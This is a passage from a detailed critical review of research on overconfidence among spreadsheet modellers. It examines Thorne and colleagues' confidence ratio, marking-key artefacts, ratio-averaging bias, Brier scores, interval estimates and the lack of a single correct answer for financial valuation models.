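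The students who heard the lecture also built their spreadsheets differently afterwards. The share who typed fixed numbers into formulas fell from 86% to 11%, and the share who kept inputs apart from outputs rose from 6% to 57%. Because the lecture taught technique as well, the gain in accuracy can't be credited to humility. The two groups also studied in different cities, and Raković and colleagues did not assign students to them at random. Still, the groups began with almost the same accuracy and the same confidence, and the gain is too large to dismiss.

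The evidence on confidence is much less clear. After the lecture, the students' average rating of their own spreadsheet's accuracy fell slightly, from 79% to 75%. Among those who did not hear it, the average rose from 79% to 88%, although their accuracy had barely improved. This suggests that repeating a task without learning the result makes people more confident but not much more accurate. But a student who calls her spreadsheet 75% accurate may mean that most of it is right, so subtracting the share of fully correct spreadsheets from these ratings would not reliably measure overconfidence.

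Raković and colleagues also report a significant fall in confidence (p = 0.008), but it is unclear what they tested. The table's label refers to a question about whether spreadsheet errors can harm business decisions, but they discuss the answers as students' beliefs about errors in their own work. The article also contradicts itself about how many students expected such errors. If the table records those beliefs, 33 of the 35 students thought after the lecture that their spreadsheets contained errors, although only six of the spreadsheets did. The lecture would then have replaced a fairly accurate view with severe underconfidence.

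Teaching style may also affect how well students judge themselves. Máté, Kiss and Csernoch (2025), in *Cognitive biases in user experience and spreadsheet programming*, asked 173 students at the University of Debrecen in Hungary to rate their spreadsheet knowledge from 0% to 100% before taking a test on paper and then in Excel. On average, the students rated themselves 47.6% but scored about 35% on both versions. On the paper test, 120 students scored below their own rating, and 127 did so in Excel.

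Most of the students had learned spreadsheets in the usual way, through the software's features. Another 27 had learned by a method called Sprego, in which students plan the steps of a solution and then build formulas from a small set of general functions. After allowing for test scores and other differences, the Sprego students' ratings were about 14 points closer to their results than those of conventionally taught students. Máté and colleagues also write that conventionally taught students were 6.7 times more likely to overestimate themselves on the paper test and 8.2 times more likely in Excel. Those figures are odds ratios, and the ratios of probabilities were smaller. Even if all 107 conventionally taught students had overestimated themselves on the paper test, 13 of the other 66 students must have too, which would make the conventionally taught students about five times as likely to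 do so.

The study cannot show that Sprego caused the difference, because Máté and colleagues did not assign students to teaching methods at random or measure their self-knowledge before the teaching began. Csernoch's research group also developed Sprego. The students rated their knowledge of spreadsheets in general rather than predicting their marks on a particular test, so a harder test would have made them look more overconfident, and an easier one might have made them look too modest.

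## The confidence ratio and the two experiments that used it

Panko asked students for probabilities instead of ratings. Thorne and colleagues kept the ratings but also marked the students' answers on a five-point scale, so they could divide one number by the other. They wrote in 2004 that no satisfactory statistical measure of overconfidence existed because the subject was so new. This overlooks psychologists' decades of work on measuring calibration, but nobody had built a measure like this for people who write spreadsheet formulas.

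### How to calculate the ratio

After finishing a set of tasks, each student rated every task from 1 to 5 for confidence in the answer and again for difficulty. On the difficulty scale, 1 meant impossibly hard and 5 meant trivially easy, so "perceived ease" is a clearer name for it. The average of the two ratings is the student's perceived score. Thorne and colleagues call this average "combined overconfidence", which is misleading because a high rating can't be judged overconfident without comparing it with the result.

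For actual accuracy, they turned the number of errors in the answer into a mark. An answer with no errors got 5, one error 4, two errors 3, three errors 2, and four or more errors 1. A task that the student did not attempt got 0. The ratio is then

confidence ratio = (0.5 × confidence + 0.5 × perceived ease) / mark

Suppose a student rates both her confidence and the task's ease at 4, and makes three errors. Her perceived score is 4 and her mark is 2, so her ratio is 4/2 = 2 and she was overconfident. If she had made no errors, her mark would have been 5 and her ratio 4/5 = 0.8, which counts as slight underconfidence. For any task a student attempts, the ratio lies between 0.2 and 5.

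Thorne and colleagues do not explain why they included perceived ease or why it makes up half of the perceived score. Perceived ease is not the same as perceived accuracy. A student might find a task very hard, work through it carefully and be certain that she got it right. She would rate her confidence 5 and the task's ease 1, for a perceived score of 3. If her answer is perfect, her ratio is 3/5 = 0.6, so she looks underconfident even though she was certain of her answer.

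The mark also depends on how the marker counts errors. If a student refers to the wrong cell in all four conditions of a long formula, a marker could reasonably count one error or four. With ratings that average 4, one error gives a ratio of 4/4 = 1, which is perfect calibration, and four errors give 4/1 = 4, which is severe overconfidence. The usual classification of spreadsheet errors separates mechanical errors, such as typing mistakes, from errors of logic and omission, but it doesn't settle such cases. Thorne and Ball (2009) point out in *A Review of Spreadsheet Error Reduction Techniques* that it is unclear whether mistyped syntax is a mechanical error or a logic error, and that omissions can overlap with the other types.

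### Mistakes in the published definition

The 2004 paper gives the formula for the ratio as the perceived error rate divided by the actual error rate. Taken literally, this reverses the meaning of the result. A student who expects to get 20% of her formulas wrong and gets 80% wrong is badly overconfident, but her ratio would be 20/80 = 0.25. Thorne and colleagues write that a value above 1 means overconfidence, which is true only if both terms measure accuracy. Their marks do measure accuracy, since 5 is the mark for a perfect answer, so the calculation makes sense and only the label "error rate" is wrong. Their later paper uses the same label.

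They also describe the ratio's scale in two incompatible ways, first as running from "1 (worst) to 5 (perfect)", then with 1 as a perfect match between expected and actual results and 5 as the worst. The second description is correct for the ratio, but the first would fit the marks, so they may have confused the two scales.

Tasks that students did not attempt are a more serious problem, because their mark is 0 and dividing by it leaves the ratio undefined. Thorne and colleagues do not explain whether they excluded these tasks or handled them another way. The choice could matter, since students who give up on a hard task are probably among the least confident.

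### Giving examples instead of writing formulas

The ratio was a by-product of Thorne and colleagues' research on whether people would make fewer errors if they did not have to write formulas. They proposed a method called example-driven modelling, in which the modeller gives the computer example inputs with the right answer for each, and a machine-learning program works out the rule. To model an exam with a pass mark of 40, the modeller might give 35 as an example of a fail and 62 as an example of a pass.

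The reasoning goes back to Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher who argued that people and computers were each doing the work that suited the other. Thorne and colleagues observe that people learn to catch a ball by practising, not by solving the equations of its flight. Thorne and Ball (2008), in *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development*, list pattern matching and thinking up real-world examples as human strengths, and mathematics and logical deduction as strengths of computers. The list doesn't quite fit the method, because a program that learns a rule from examples is matching patterns, which Thorne and Ball count as a weakness of computers. But the practical claim that people find examples easier than formulas doesn't depend on the list.

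Thorne and Ball (2008) illustrate the method with a spreadsheet that assesses whether a business deserves credit. It rejects applicants whose previous debts exceed 10% of their current year's sales. To reach the best class, an applicant also needs a net worth of at least 50,000, at least 2 on one credit index, at least 70 on another and exactly 1 on a third. The modeller writes some examples that meet each condition and some that fail it, such as one applicant with a net worth of 66,000 and another with less than 50,000. A neural network then learns the rule from the examples.

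People can also mislabel examples, and may have done so here. Two of the ten examples that Thorne and Ball print meet all of those conditions but have different class labels. Unless some further condition separates them, one of the labels is wrong, and the network would learn from it.

Correct examples may also be too few or too far apart. A fail at 35 and a pass at 62 are both right, but they fit any pass mark from 36 to 62, so a program that saw only those two would have to guess the pass mark. Writing a correct formula completes the model, but a program still has to learn a model from correct examples. This matters for both experiments because Thorne and colleagues marked the examples, not models that a program had learned from them.

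### The 2004 experiment

Thorne and colleagues tested 57 students, some in the final year of a business information systems degree and others taking a master's in information systems. All had taken a course that covered spreadsheets, and all attended a short refresher lecture on formulas. They then wrote formulas for five tasks, on paper and without a time limit. Each formula had to turn students' marks into grades. The simplest produced only "pass" or "fail". Later tasks had up to five grades, and some had grade boundaries that could change.

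To show that the tasks became more complex, the researchers used a measure that Maurice Halstead had devised for software:

complexity = (2 × distinct operands) / (distinct operators × total operands)

Operands are the cell references and numbers in a formula, and operators are its functions and symbols. Despite the name, a lower score means a more complex formula. For example, =IF(C5>=40,"Pass","Fail") has two operands (C5 and 40), each occurring once, and three operators (IF, > and =), so it scores (2 × 2)/(3 × 2) = 0.67. Thorne and colleagues give almost the same score, 0.66, for their first task. The other four tasks scored 0.33, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.04.

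On average, 80% of the formulas were wrong, and students made about four mistakes per task. They did worse as the formulas became more complex. Thorne and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of working memory, which the psychologist George Miller estimated could hold seven items, plus or minus two. A formula with several nested conditions soon exceeds that. They also describe the fall in accuracy as a negative exponential curve, though five tasks are too few to distinguish that shape from many others.

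The same students then did the same five tasks by giving an example of each grade. The researchers checked the examples by entering them into formulas they knew were correct. This time, 98% of answers were right and students made an average of 0.3 mistakes per task.

These two figures are hard to reconcile if "answers" means complete answers to a task. If only 2% of those were wrong, each wrong answer would have contained about 15 mistakes on average (0.3/0.02), which is implausible for tasks with at most five grades. The 98% may instead be the share of individual examples or values that were correct. In that case, the share of students who completed a whole task without a mistake could have been as low as 70%, if each mistake was in a different student's answer. That would still be far higher than the 20% who got the formulas right, but the gap would be smaller than between 98% and 20%.

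The comparison also favours examples in two other ways. The students had already worked through every problem once by the time they gave their examples. They also only had to understand the grading rule to give an example, whereas writing a formula required knowing how to express the rule in Excel as well. Better results with examples were therefore to be expected. Thorne and Ball later summarised the result as 2% of *models* with errors, but no program had turned the students' examples into models.

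The confidence ratio was above 1 for formulas, and Thorne and colleagues conclude that the traditional approach "leads to overconfidence". With examples, the ratio was close to 1, rising from just below 1 on the easiest task to just above 1 on the hardest. The researchers plotted the ratios but did not list the values or the underlying ratings.

The finding on formulas is weaker than it looks, because the marking key almost guarantees it. An answer with four or more errors gets a mark of 1, and dividing by 1 leaves the perceived score unchanged. Since ratings also start at 1, a student with that mark can't appear underconfident, however low her ratings are. If she gives 2 for both confidence and ease, she clearly doubts her answer, but her ratio is 2, the same as that of a student who gave two 4s and made three errors. Many of the formulas were probably in this lowest category, because the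 wrong ones contained five mistakes on average if the correct ones contained none.

Correct answers have the opposite problem, because they get a mark of 5 and so their ratio can never be above 1. A student who had no idea how well she was doing might have rated her confidence as 3 for everything in both halves of the experiment. Her ratio would then have been 3 on her worst formulas and 0.6 on her correct examples, although she was equally confident about both.

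The students were probably overconfident about their formulas. Panko's students were overconfident by a measure without this defect, and few people would expect an error rate as high as 80%. But we would need the ratings themselves to know how overconfident these students were. They did notice that formulas were harder, rating them as more difficult than examples on the same tasks.

### The later experiment

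Thorne, Ball and Lawson (2008), in *Concerning the feasibility of example-driven modelling techniques*, improved on this design. They had master's students do five tasks of the same kind, but randomly assigned each student either to write formulas or to give examples, so nobody did a task twice. The formula group worked in Excel and the example group on paper. The paper does not state the group sizes, but the totals in its significance tests suggest about two dozen students in each.

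The tasks again became harder. The first task was to give a pass or a fail based on one exam mark. The last had an exam mark, a coursework mark and four possible grades, and a student could get a grade only if both marks fell within its range.

Depending on the task, 30% to 66% of the formulas were correct, compared with 60% to 78% of the example answers. The example group's lead was statistically significant only on the last task (p = 0.038 by Fisher's exact test). That evidence is weaker than it seems, because the p-value appears to count only differences in the expected direction, as Panko's did, and counting both directions would roughly double it. It was also the strongest of five results, and running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance.

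Thorne and colleagues suggest that giving examples helps only when a task is difficult enough. That may be right, but an experiment with groups this small could easily miss a real advantage on the easier tasks. The result agrees with the 2004 experiment's main finding that people make fewer errors with examples than with formulas. It also suggests that examples are much less safe than the earlier 98% implied, since up to 40% of answers contained an error.

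Both groups were mostly underconfident, with confidence ratios between about 0.75 and 1.05 on every task. Thorne and colleagues call this unusual, because other research had shown that spreadsheet developers are usually overconfident. But they conclude that giving examples is "less prone to overconfidence" than writing formulas. Their experiment can't support this, because neither group was more than slightly overconfident.

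They also say that the example group judged its own work more consistently, because its ratios varied less from task to task. The ratings suggest that this consistency was not a sign of better judgement. Students in the formula group found the later tasks harder and were less sure that they had completed them, so their ratings moved in the same direction as their results. In the example group the ratings hardly changed, although the share of correct answers varied by 18 percentage points. If a student gives every answer the same rating, her ratings will look consistent but can't be used to find the wrong answers.

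### Why overconfidence turned into underconfidence

Students are very unlikely to have become modest between 2004 and the later experiment, but the marking key did change. The table shows how that change affects a student whose ratings for confidence and ease average 4.

| Errors in the answer | Mark in 2004 | Mark in the later experiment | Ratio in 2004 | Ratio in the later experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
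| None | 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two | 3 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Three | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Four or more | 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Not attempted | 0 | 1 | Undefined | 4.0 |

The new key halves the ratio for the worst answers and cuts it by a third for answers with three errors, even if the student feels and performs as before. Thorne and colleagues do not explain the change, and they refer readers to the 2004 paper for details of the calculation. They may have wanted to avoid dividing by zero. Once an unattempted task gets a mark of 1, the worst attempt has to get at least 2. That leaves four marks for attempted answers, so answers with two errors and answers with three have to share one.

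How much this lowered the overall ratios depends on how many errors each wrong answer contained, which they do not report. The effect would have been greatest on the hardest formula task, where only 30% of answers were right. Suppose that every wrong answer contained four or more errors. The average mark would be

- new key: 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9
- old key: 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2

If the researchers divided the group's average rating by its average mark, the old key would have made the ratio about 32% higher (2.9/2.2 = 1.32). A ratio of 0.9 would have become about 1.2, and the group would have looked overconfident. The effect could be larger if they averaged the students' individual ratios, because the worst answers would then count for more. With that method, the increase would be about 85% if all the students gave the same ratings. If every wrong answer contained only one or two errors,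 the change of key would have made no difference.

So the new key could explain why the formula group looked underconfident on the hardest task. It explains much less about the example group. A student could answer the last task with four examples, one for each grade, so she would probably have had to get all of them wrong to make four errors, and the first task needed only two examples. Few students in the example group can have made enough errors for the new key to matter, yet this group was underconfident too.

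For the formula group, Excel may have mattered more than the marking. The students in 2004 wrote their formulas on paper, where a missing bracket is easy to overlook. Excel rejects many badly formed formulas and shows the result of the others, so a student can type in a mark of 39 and see whether the answer is "fail". This helps students correct mistakes and recognise when they have failed. Both would lower the ratio by making the students better calibrated, which the new key would not do. Consistent with this, the formula group got between 30% and 66% of its answers right, compared with an average of 20% in 2004. The hard-easy effect also predicts less overconfidence when people do better.

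The most likely reason the example group looked slightly underconfident is the limit on the ratio for correct answers. A student with a perfect answer gets a ratio of 1 only if she is completely confident and gives the task the highest possible rating for ease. If she is completely confident but rates the task as average in difficulty, her ratio is (5 + 3)/2 divided by 5, or 0.8. On every task, at least 60% of this group's answers were right, so most of its ratios could not have been above 1, and even a sensible group that did this well would look slightly underconfident.

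That explanation does not easily fit the 2004 results. Nearly all the examples were right then too, but the ratio was close to 1, so those students must have given ratings close to the maximum. Perhaps giving examples seemed very easy to them because they had just struggled to write formulas for the same tasks. The students in the later experiment used only one method, so they had nothing to compare it with. Researchers could test this guess by having half the students give examples first.

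The students may also have differed. Those in the later experiment were all taking master's degrees, while some in 2004 were undergraduates. More advanced students might be better at judging their own work, although neither paper gives evidence of this.

These explanations could all be true, and Thorne and colleagues changed so much at once that nobody can tell from the published results how much each contributed. The effect of the marking key would be the easiest to isolate, since anyone with the original answers could mark them again with both keys and compare the ratios. Until someone does, it would be wrong to conclude from these experiments that one group of students was more overconfident than the other.

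In their list of limitations, Thorne and colleagues acknowledge that statistics based on graded marks would be more sensitive to the choice of marking scheme, but they dismiss the concern, saying that they had marked every answer simply as right or wrong. That is true of their accuracy figures and significance tests, but they used graded marks for one result, the confidence ratio.

### No known use on working professionals

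Thorne and colleagues recognised that testing only students was a weakness. In 2004 they wrote that it would be very useful to check their findings in a real business, and in the later paper they named the academic sample as the experiment's first limitation. No known published study has since used the ratio on professional modellers.

Their later work focused more on example-driven modelling than on overconfidence. In his doctoral thesis, *An alternative modelling technique for the reduction of error*, Thorne (2008) applied the method to a spreadsheet that estimates the risk of anaesthesia for patients having cardiovascular surgery, and reported that the example-driven model outperformed the equivalent spreadsheet model. *The potential of example driven modelling for decision support spreadsheets* (Thorne and Ball, 2009) also compared an example-driven model with a real spreadsheet. Comparisons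 like these test which model is more accurate without measuring how accurate its builder believed it to be.

*Reducing Error in Spreadsheets* (Thorne, Ball and Lawson, 2012), the journal article that came out of this research, is the most obvious place to look for a larger test of the ratio. Its abstract describes an experiment on whether participants can give satisfactory examples, and mentions neither the ratio nor working professionals.

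AlTarawneh and Thorne surveyed working researchers but did not check their spreadsheets, so they had no measure of actual accuracy to use as the ratio's denominator. More recently, Thorne (2025) tested AI systems on spreadsheet tasks in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, scoring each system on how much of a task it got right. Other researchers studying overconfidence in spreadsheet users, such as Raković and colleagues, used their own rating questions.

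Using the ratio on professionals would require willing participants and a thorough audit of each spreadsheet, because a working spreadsheet has no correct solution to mark against, as a classroom task does. The marking key would also need to change. At the average error rate in laboratory studies, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas would contain about four errors and get the lowest mark in the 2004 key, and a larger one would almost always get that mark. The ratio would then equal the perceived score for nearly everybody, and the most overconfident modeller would be the one who gave the highest ratings. A key based on the share of formulas with errors would avoid this, but its results would not be comparable with those of either experiment.

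## What the confidence ratio measures well and badly

Some faults of the confidence ratio come from dividing one number by another, so a better marking key would not fix them. The ratio is still attractive because division gives a single number with no units, which lets a researcher compare overconfidence across spreadsheets, bridge designs and epidemic forecasts. Thorne and colleagues thought their measure was more transparent than existing ones and showed the contrast between formulas and examples more clearly.

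The ratio can also distinguish between modellers who have the same difference score. Suppose one modeller believes that 90% of her models are right when 60% are, and another believes that 40% of hers are right when 10% are. Both are overconfident by 30 percentage points, but their ratios are 1.5 and 4. The second modeller thinks she has four times as many correct models as she does.

### Ratings have no true zero

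Division makes sense only on a scale where zero means "none", such as length. Confidence ratings have no such zero, so a rating of 4 does not mean twice as much confidence as a rating of 2. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, a comparison of ways to score forecasts, similarly notes that percentage errors suit only data with a meaningful zero.

The ratings and marks in the 2004 experiment started at 1 for any task a student attempted. A student whose ratings averaged 4 and whose answer got a mark of 2 had a ratio of 2. If both scales had run from 0 to 4 instead, the same confidence and performance would have been scored as 3 and 1, giving a ratio of 3. A ratio above 1 stays above 1 when the numbering changes, so it still shows the direction of the mistake, but its size depends on the arbitrary choice of where the scales start.

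The ends of the scale limit the ratio, as they did in 2004, when a perfect answer could never have a ratio above 1 and the worst attempt could never have one below 1. Using percentages, which have a true zero, only partly solves this. A modeller with 80% of her models right cannot have a ratio above 1.25 (100/80), while one with 20% right can reach 5. The difference score is similarly limited, to 20 and 80 points respectively. Accurate professionals therefore have less room to be overconfident than inaccurate novices, which affects comparisons between the two groups.

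Low scorers would tend to have high ratios even without these limits. Krueger and Heck (2021), in *The End of Overconfidence*, simulated 5,000 people whose real scores and estimates of their own scores both averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 15 and a correlation of 0.55. The group as a whole was not overconfident. But, much as Moore and Healy argue, imperfect self-knowledge keeps people's estimates closer to the average than their scores. With these settings, people who score 20 estimate 33.5 on average, and people who score 80 estimate 66.5. Subtracting score from estimate gives +13.5 and −13.5, which are errors of equal size. Dividing estimate by score gives 1.68 and 0.83, so the low scorers appear to misjudge themselves far more.

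### Averaging ratios

Averaging confidence ratios can make a modeller look overconfident even when her mistakes are equal and opposite. Suppose her ratio is 2 on one project, meaning she believed she was twice as accurate as she was, and 0.5 on another, meaning she believed she was half as accurate as she was. Her average ratio is 1.25. On Thorne's scale, overconfidence can raise the ratio from 1 to 5, while underconfidence can lower it only to 0.2.

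The average confidence ratio can suggest overconfidence even when ratings are pure guesswork. If ratings and marks are independent and each takes the values 1 to 5 equally often, both average 3 and ratios above 1 are as common as ratios below 1, but the average ratio is 1.37.

Taking logarithms before averaging fixes this. The base-2 logarithms of 2 and 0.5 are +1 and −1, which average to zero, and zero corresponds to a ratio of 1. The geometric mean gives the same answer, since the square root of 2 × 0.5 is 1. The geometric mean is also exactly 1 in the guesswork example.

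Forecasters face the same problem. Tofallis (2021), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, points out that the percentage error most businesses use favours methods whose predictions are too low, and examines the logarithm of prediction divided by actual value as an alternative. *Backtesting forecast accuracy* (2015) proposes a test that uses the geometric mean of observed values divided by forecasts to decide whether to reject a model, and applies it to the money insurers set aside for claims. Both methods need numbers above zero, so logarithms would not have helped with the tasks that students left unattempted in 2004. They also do not remove the limits at the ends of the scale.

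A researcher can also divide the group's average perceived accuracy by its average actual accuracy. That avoids the upward bias, but it hides how much individuals differ.

The bias would matter more if an employer used the ratio to reward good judgement. Suppose a modeller knows that either 40% or 80% of her formulas will prove right, and thinks the two equally likely. Her honest estimate is 60%, which will give a ratio of 1.5 or 0.75, an average of 0.375 away from the ideal ratio of 1. If she says 40% instead, her ratio will be 1 or 0.5 and her average miss will fall to 0.25, so she can expect a better score by claiming less than she believes. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* finds the same weakness in common forecast scores, some of which reward pessimism and others optimism. Squaring the logarithm of the ratio would reduce the incentive to understate but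 not remove it, since her best answer would then be about 57%.

### Accuracy or errors

A modeller who thinks 87% of her work is right also thinks 13% of it is wrong. The difference score is the same size whichever figure a researcher uses, but the confidence ratio can change a great deal. Members of Panko's groups of three expected a 13% chance of error, and 27% of the groups' spreadsheets were wrong. Dividing perceived by actual accuracy gives 87/73, or 1.2, which looks like mild overconfidence. Dividing actual by expected errors gives 27/13, or 2.1, so errors were about twice as common as the members expected.

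The choice can even change which of two people looks more overconfident:

| | Believed right | Actually right | Accuracy ratio | Error ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful modeller | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 2.0 | 5 points |
| Careless modeller | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20 points |

The careless modeller is more overconfident by the accuracy ratio and the careful one by the error ratio. Both ratios are valid, but the accuracy ratio is more useful to an office that wants to know how much usable work to expect, and the error ratio where errors are rare and dangerous. If an engineer believes that 99.9% of her designs are safe but only 99% are, her accuracy ratio is just 1.009, although ten times as many designs are unsafe as she thinks.

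Comparing odds avoids the choice between accuracy and errors, because swapping one for the other only inverts the ratio. The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For Panko's groups, the believed odds were 87/13 and the actual odds were 73/27, so the believed odds were about 2.5 times too high. This figure is also the product of the accuracy ratio and the error ratio. The comparison doesn't work when someone is always right or always wrong, which happens often in small samples, and odds are harder to explain to a client.

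### What the ratio misses

The ratio compares averages, so it cannot show whether a modeller knows which of her models to trust. The table shows four imaginary modellers, each of whom built 100 models and got 60 right.

| | Confidence stated, and results | Ratio | Difference | Average squared gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% for 50 models (35 right), 60% for 50 (25 right) | 1.25 | 15 points | 0.025 | 0.255 |
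| Beth | 60% for all 100 (60 right) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Carol | 90% for 50 (45 right), 30% for 50 (15 right) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Dawn | 90% for 50 (25 right), 30% for 50 (35 right) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.390 |

Beth, Carol and Dawn all have a perfect confidence ratio and a perfect difference score. But Dawn trusts the wrong models, and anyone who followed her advice would do worse than by choosing at random. The average squared gap, which summarises the calibration curve, reveals Dawn's misplaced confidence, but only the Brier score distinguishes Beth from Carol.

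The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each model, the researcher takes the stated probability of being right, subtracts 1 if the model was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average over all the models, and lower is better. A modeller scores better if her probabilities are well calibrated and if she can tell good models from bad. She gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes, whereas the confidence ratio can give her a reason to misstate it.

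The Brier score does not measure overconfidence on its own, though. Ann and Beth have almost the same score even though only Ann is overconfident, because squaring again removes the sign. The score also depends on how hard the work is. Someone who is right half the time and says "50%" about every model is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, much worse than Carol.

These measures also need different amounts of data. If an auditor can only call a model right or wrong, one model is never enough for the ratio, because actual accuracy is then either 100% or zero. Even ten models give only a rough estimate. Suppose a modeller expects nine of her ten models to be right and six are, for a ratio of 1.5. The 95% confidence interval for her long-run accuracy is 26% to 88%, so her long-run ratio could be anything from 1.0 to 3.4. If 60 of 100 models were right, the range would narrow to between 1.3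 and 1.8.

A calibration curve needs even more models, because it divides them among several levels of confidence. With 100 models and five levels, each point on the curve comes from about 20 models and can easily be 10 percentage points off by chance. Few modellers build 100 models that are later checked. A firm may have to settle for a difference score or ratio from a few dozen models, which it should report with a margin of error.

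### A better ratio for intervals

*Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) uses a ratio that avoids many of these problems, but it works only for models that produce numbers. The ratio is the error a person expects, as implied by her intervals, divided by the error she actually makes. Values below 1 mean overconfidence, whereas in Thorne's ratio values above 1 do.

Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a bridge will cost between 40 and 60 million. If her uncertainty follows a normal distribution centred on 50 million, she expects an average error of about 4.9 million. If her central estimates for many such bridges are actually off by an average of 12 million, her confidence ratio is 4.9/12, or about 0.4. The ratio works well here because money has a true zero, no marking scheme limits the size of an error, and small errors count for less than large ones.

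Soll and Klayman found that people's intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. On the same assumption of normal errors, 90% intervals that narrow would contain the truth about 49% of the time. Similarly, Haran reports in a doctoral dissertation that 90% intervals typically contain the right answer about half the time.

The hit rate alone can exaggerate overconfidence. If a forecaster makes half her 90% intervals 50% too wide and the other half 50% too narrow, their average width is right, but her hit rate is only about 79%. The wide intervals gain fewer hits than the narrow ones lose. Soll and Klayman's ratio would be 1. They found that uneven widths explained some of the apparent overconfidence in their experiments, but most of it came from intervals that were too narrow on average.

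### The question changes the answer

The evidence suggests that modellers often estimate their own accuracy when asked, and that their answer depends on the question. All these measures assume that modellers already have an estimate and only need to report it.

With intervals, the confidence ratio can depend on how people are asked about their confidence. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), who asked people for ranges that they were, say, 90% sure contained a quantity such as the population of Spain. The same people then estimated how often their ranges would be right, and gave much lower figures, such as 50%. If the ranges were right about half the time, as is typical, the same people and ranges would give a confidence ratio of 1.8 using the 90% and 1.0 using the 50%.

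*Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports two experiments in which people were overconfident when they had to produce intervals, but the overconfidence almost disappeared when they judged the probability that the same intervals contained the answer. In Haran's related method, people assign a probability to each of a set of bins that cover the whole range of possible values, which reduces overprecision and sometimes removes it. A firm could use this method at little cost, and it would make modellers think about values they might otherwise ignore.

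An experiment at the University of Nottingham tested whether people's choices about money reveal what they really believe. Participants took a quiz in which they had to say which of two cities was larger. One group of 46 stated their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Another 40 chose repeatedly between a sure payment and a bet that paid £10 if their answer was right. Someone who preferred the bet to a sure £6 but not to a sure £7 was apparently between 60% and 70% confident.

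The two methods gave different results. People who stated a percentage were overconfident by 7 points on the harder questions and underconfident by 11.5 on the easier ones, the usual hard-easy effect. Over all the questions they were underconfident by only 2.7 points, which could be chance. People who placed bets seemed underconfident on every question, and by 21 points overall. On a question that 68% of people got right, underconfidence of 2.7 and 21 points would give ratios of about 0.96 and 0.69.

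Bets can understate confidence, because a person who dislikes risk may take a sure £6 instead of betting, even if she is 70% confident. Nearly half of those who placed bets appeared less than 50% confident on average, which makes little sense when a coin toss would be right half the time. After the researchers allowed for each person's attitude to risk, the underconfidence fell from 21 points to 9. People who were more averse to risk also stated lower confidence when they gave a plain percentage. A cautious modeller may therefore have a lower ratio than a bold one, even if both judge their own work equally well.

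Motives other than confidence can affect paid choices. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, repeated a 2005 experiment in which people voted on whether a bonus should go to the top half in a test or be awarded by a lottery with even odds. In the original, most people facing a hard test with real money at stake preferred the lottery, which looked like underplacement. In Protte's version, nearly three quarters preferred the test. Confidence affected their votes, but some also wanted control over the result or thought a bonus should reward performance. Someone who chooses the test for those reasons may not be sure of doing well.

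For spreadsheets, the simplest precaution is to ask every modeller the question in the same words and to publish the wording with the ratio. This would not reveal anyone's true confidence, but it would keep readers from mistaking the effect of a reworded question for a change in the modellers.

### When nobody has the right answer

Actual accuracy can be just as uncertain when there is no correct solution to compare against. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) shows that another expert's answer, the obvious substitute, can be a poor one.

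Lu and colleagues took 137 valuation models that practising financial analysts had built for commercial work. The models covered 65 companies, with two or three models of each company built independently by different analysts. They graded one analyst's model against another's, treating the second as correct. They compared up to nine figures, including forecast revenue, the value of a share and the discount rate, which converts future cash into today's money. A figure passed if it was within 5% of the other analyst's for revenue, 10% for the share value and half a percentage point for the discount rate.

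Across 108 such comparisons, the median score was 0.33, so a typical model matched the other on only a third of the figures. Differences in timing do not explain this, because the median was still 0.33 for models that used accounts from the same year.

Lu and colleagues did not ask the analysts how confident they were. But suppose that an analyst with a typical score believed 90% of her figures were right. Her confidence ratio would depend heavily on how much disagreement the grader allowed:

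| Tolerance | Median score | Ratio if the analyst is 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| Twice as wide | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| Three times as wide | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Four times as wide | 0.80 | 1.1 |

Agreement was highest for figures that analysts can look up. Analysts agreed on the interest rate on safe government debt in 66% of comparisons, on next year's revenue in 47% and on the discount rate in only 13%. The median gap between two analysts' discount rates was about 1.5 percentage points. If a company's cash flow will grow by 2% a year forever, raising the discount rate by that much, from 9% to 10.5%, cuts the company's value by about 18%.

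Lu and colleagues conclude that a difference from one analyst's estimate is not necessarily an error, because competent people can reasonably disagree. That is right for a single comparison, but widespread disagreement does limit how accurate the group can be. Two valuations that differ by 25% cannot both be within 10% of the truth, and 25% was the median difference. So in half of the comparisons at most one analyst can have been that close, and at most 75% of the valuations overall. If the analysts had been 90% sure of coming within 10%, they would have been overconfident as a group, with a ratio of at least 1.2, and nobody would need the right answer to know it. (This assumes that both analysts valued the company at the same date, which was not true of every pair.)

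Lu and colleagues recommend checking arithmetic exactly and comparing matters of judgement with the range found in professional practice, rather than using one answer key. They built a test this way and gave it to 55 people. Senior analysts averaged 88 out of 100, junior analysts 66 and finance students 43, so the test can distinguish skilled modellers from unskilled ones. Its scores are less suitable as the denominator of a confidence ratio, because a figure that most of the profession would accept can still prove wrong. If all the analysts in an industry expected too much growth, their figures would fall within the normal range and none of them would look overconfident.

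### Whether a ratio can describe a person

A manager who sees a ratio of 1.5 can fairly conclude that the modeller is an overconfident person only if the modeller would also be overconfident on other tasks and at other times.

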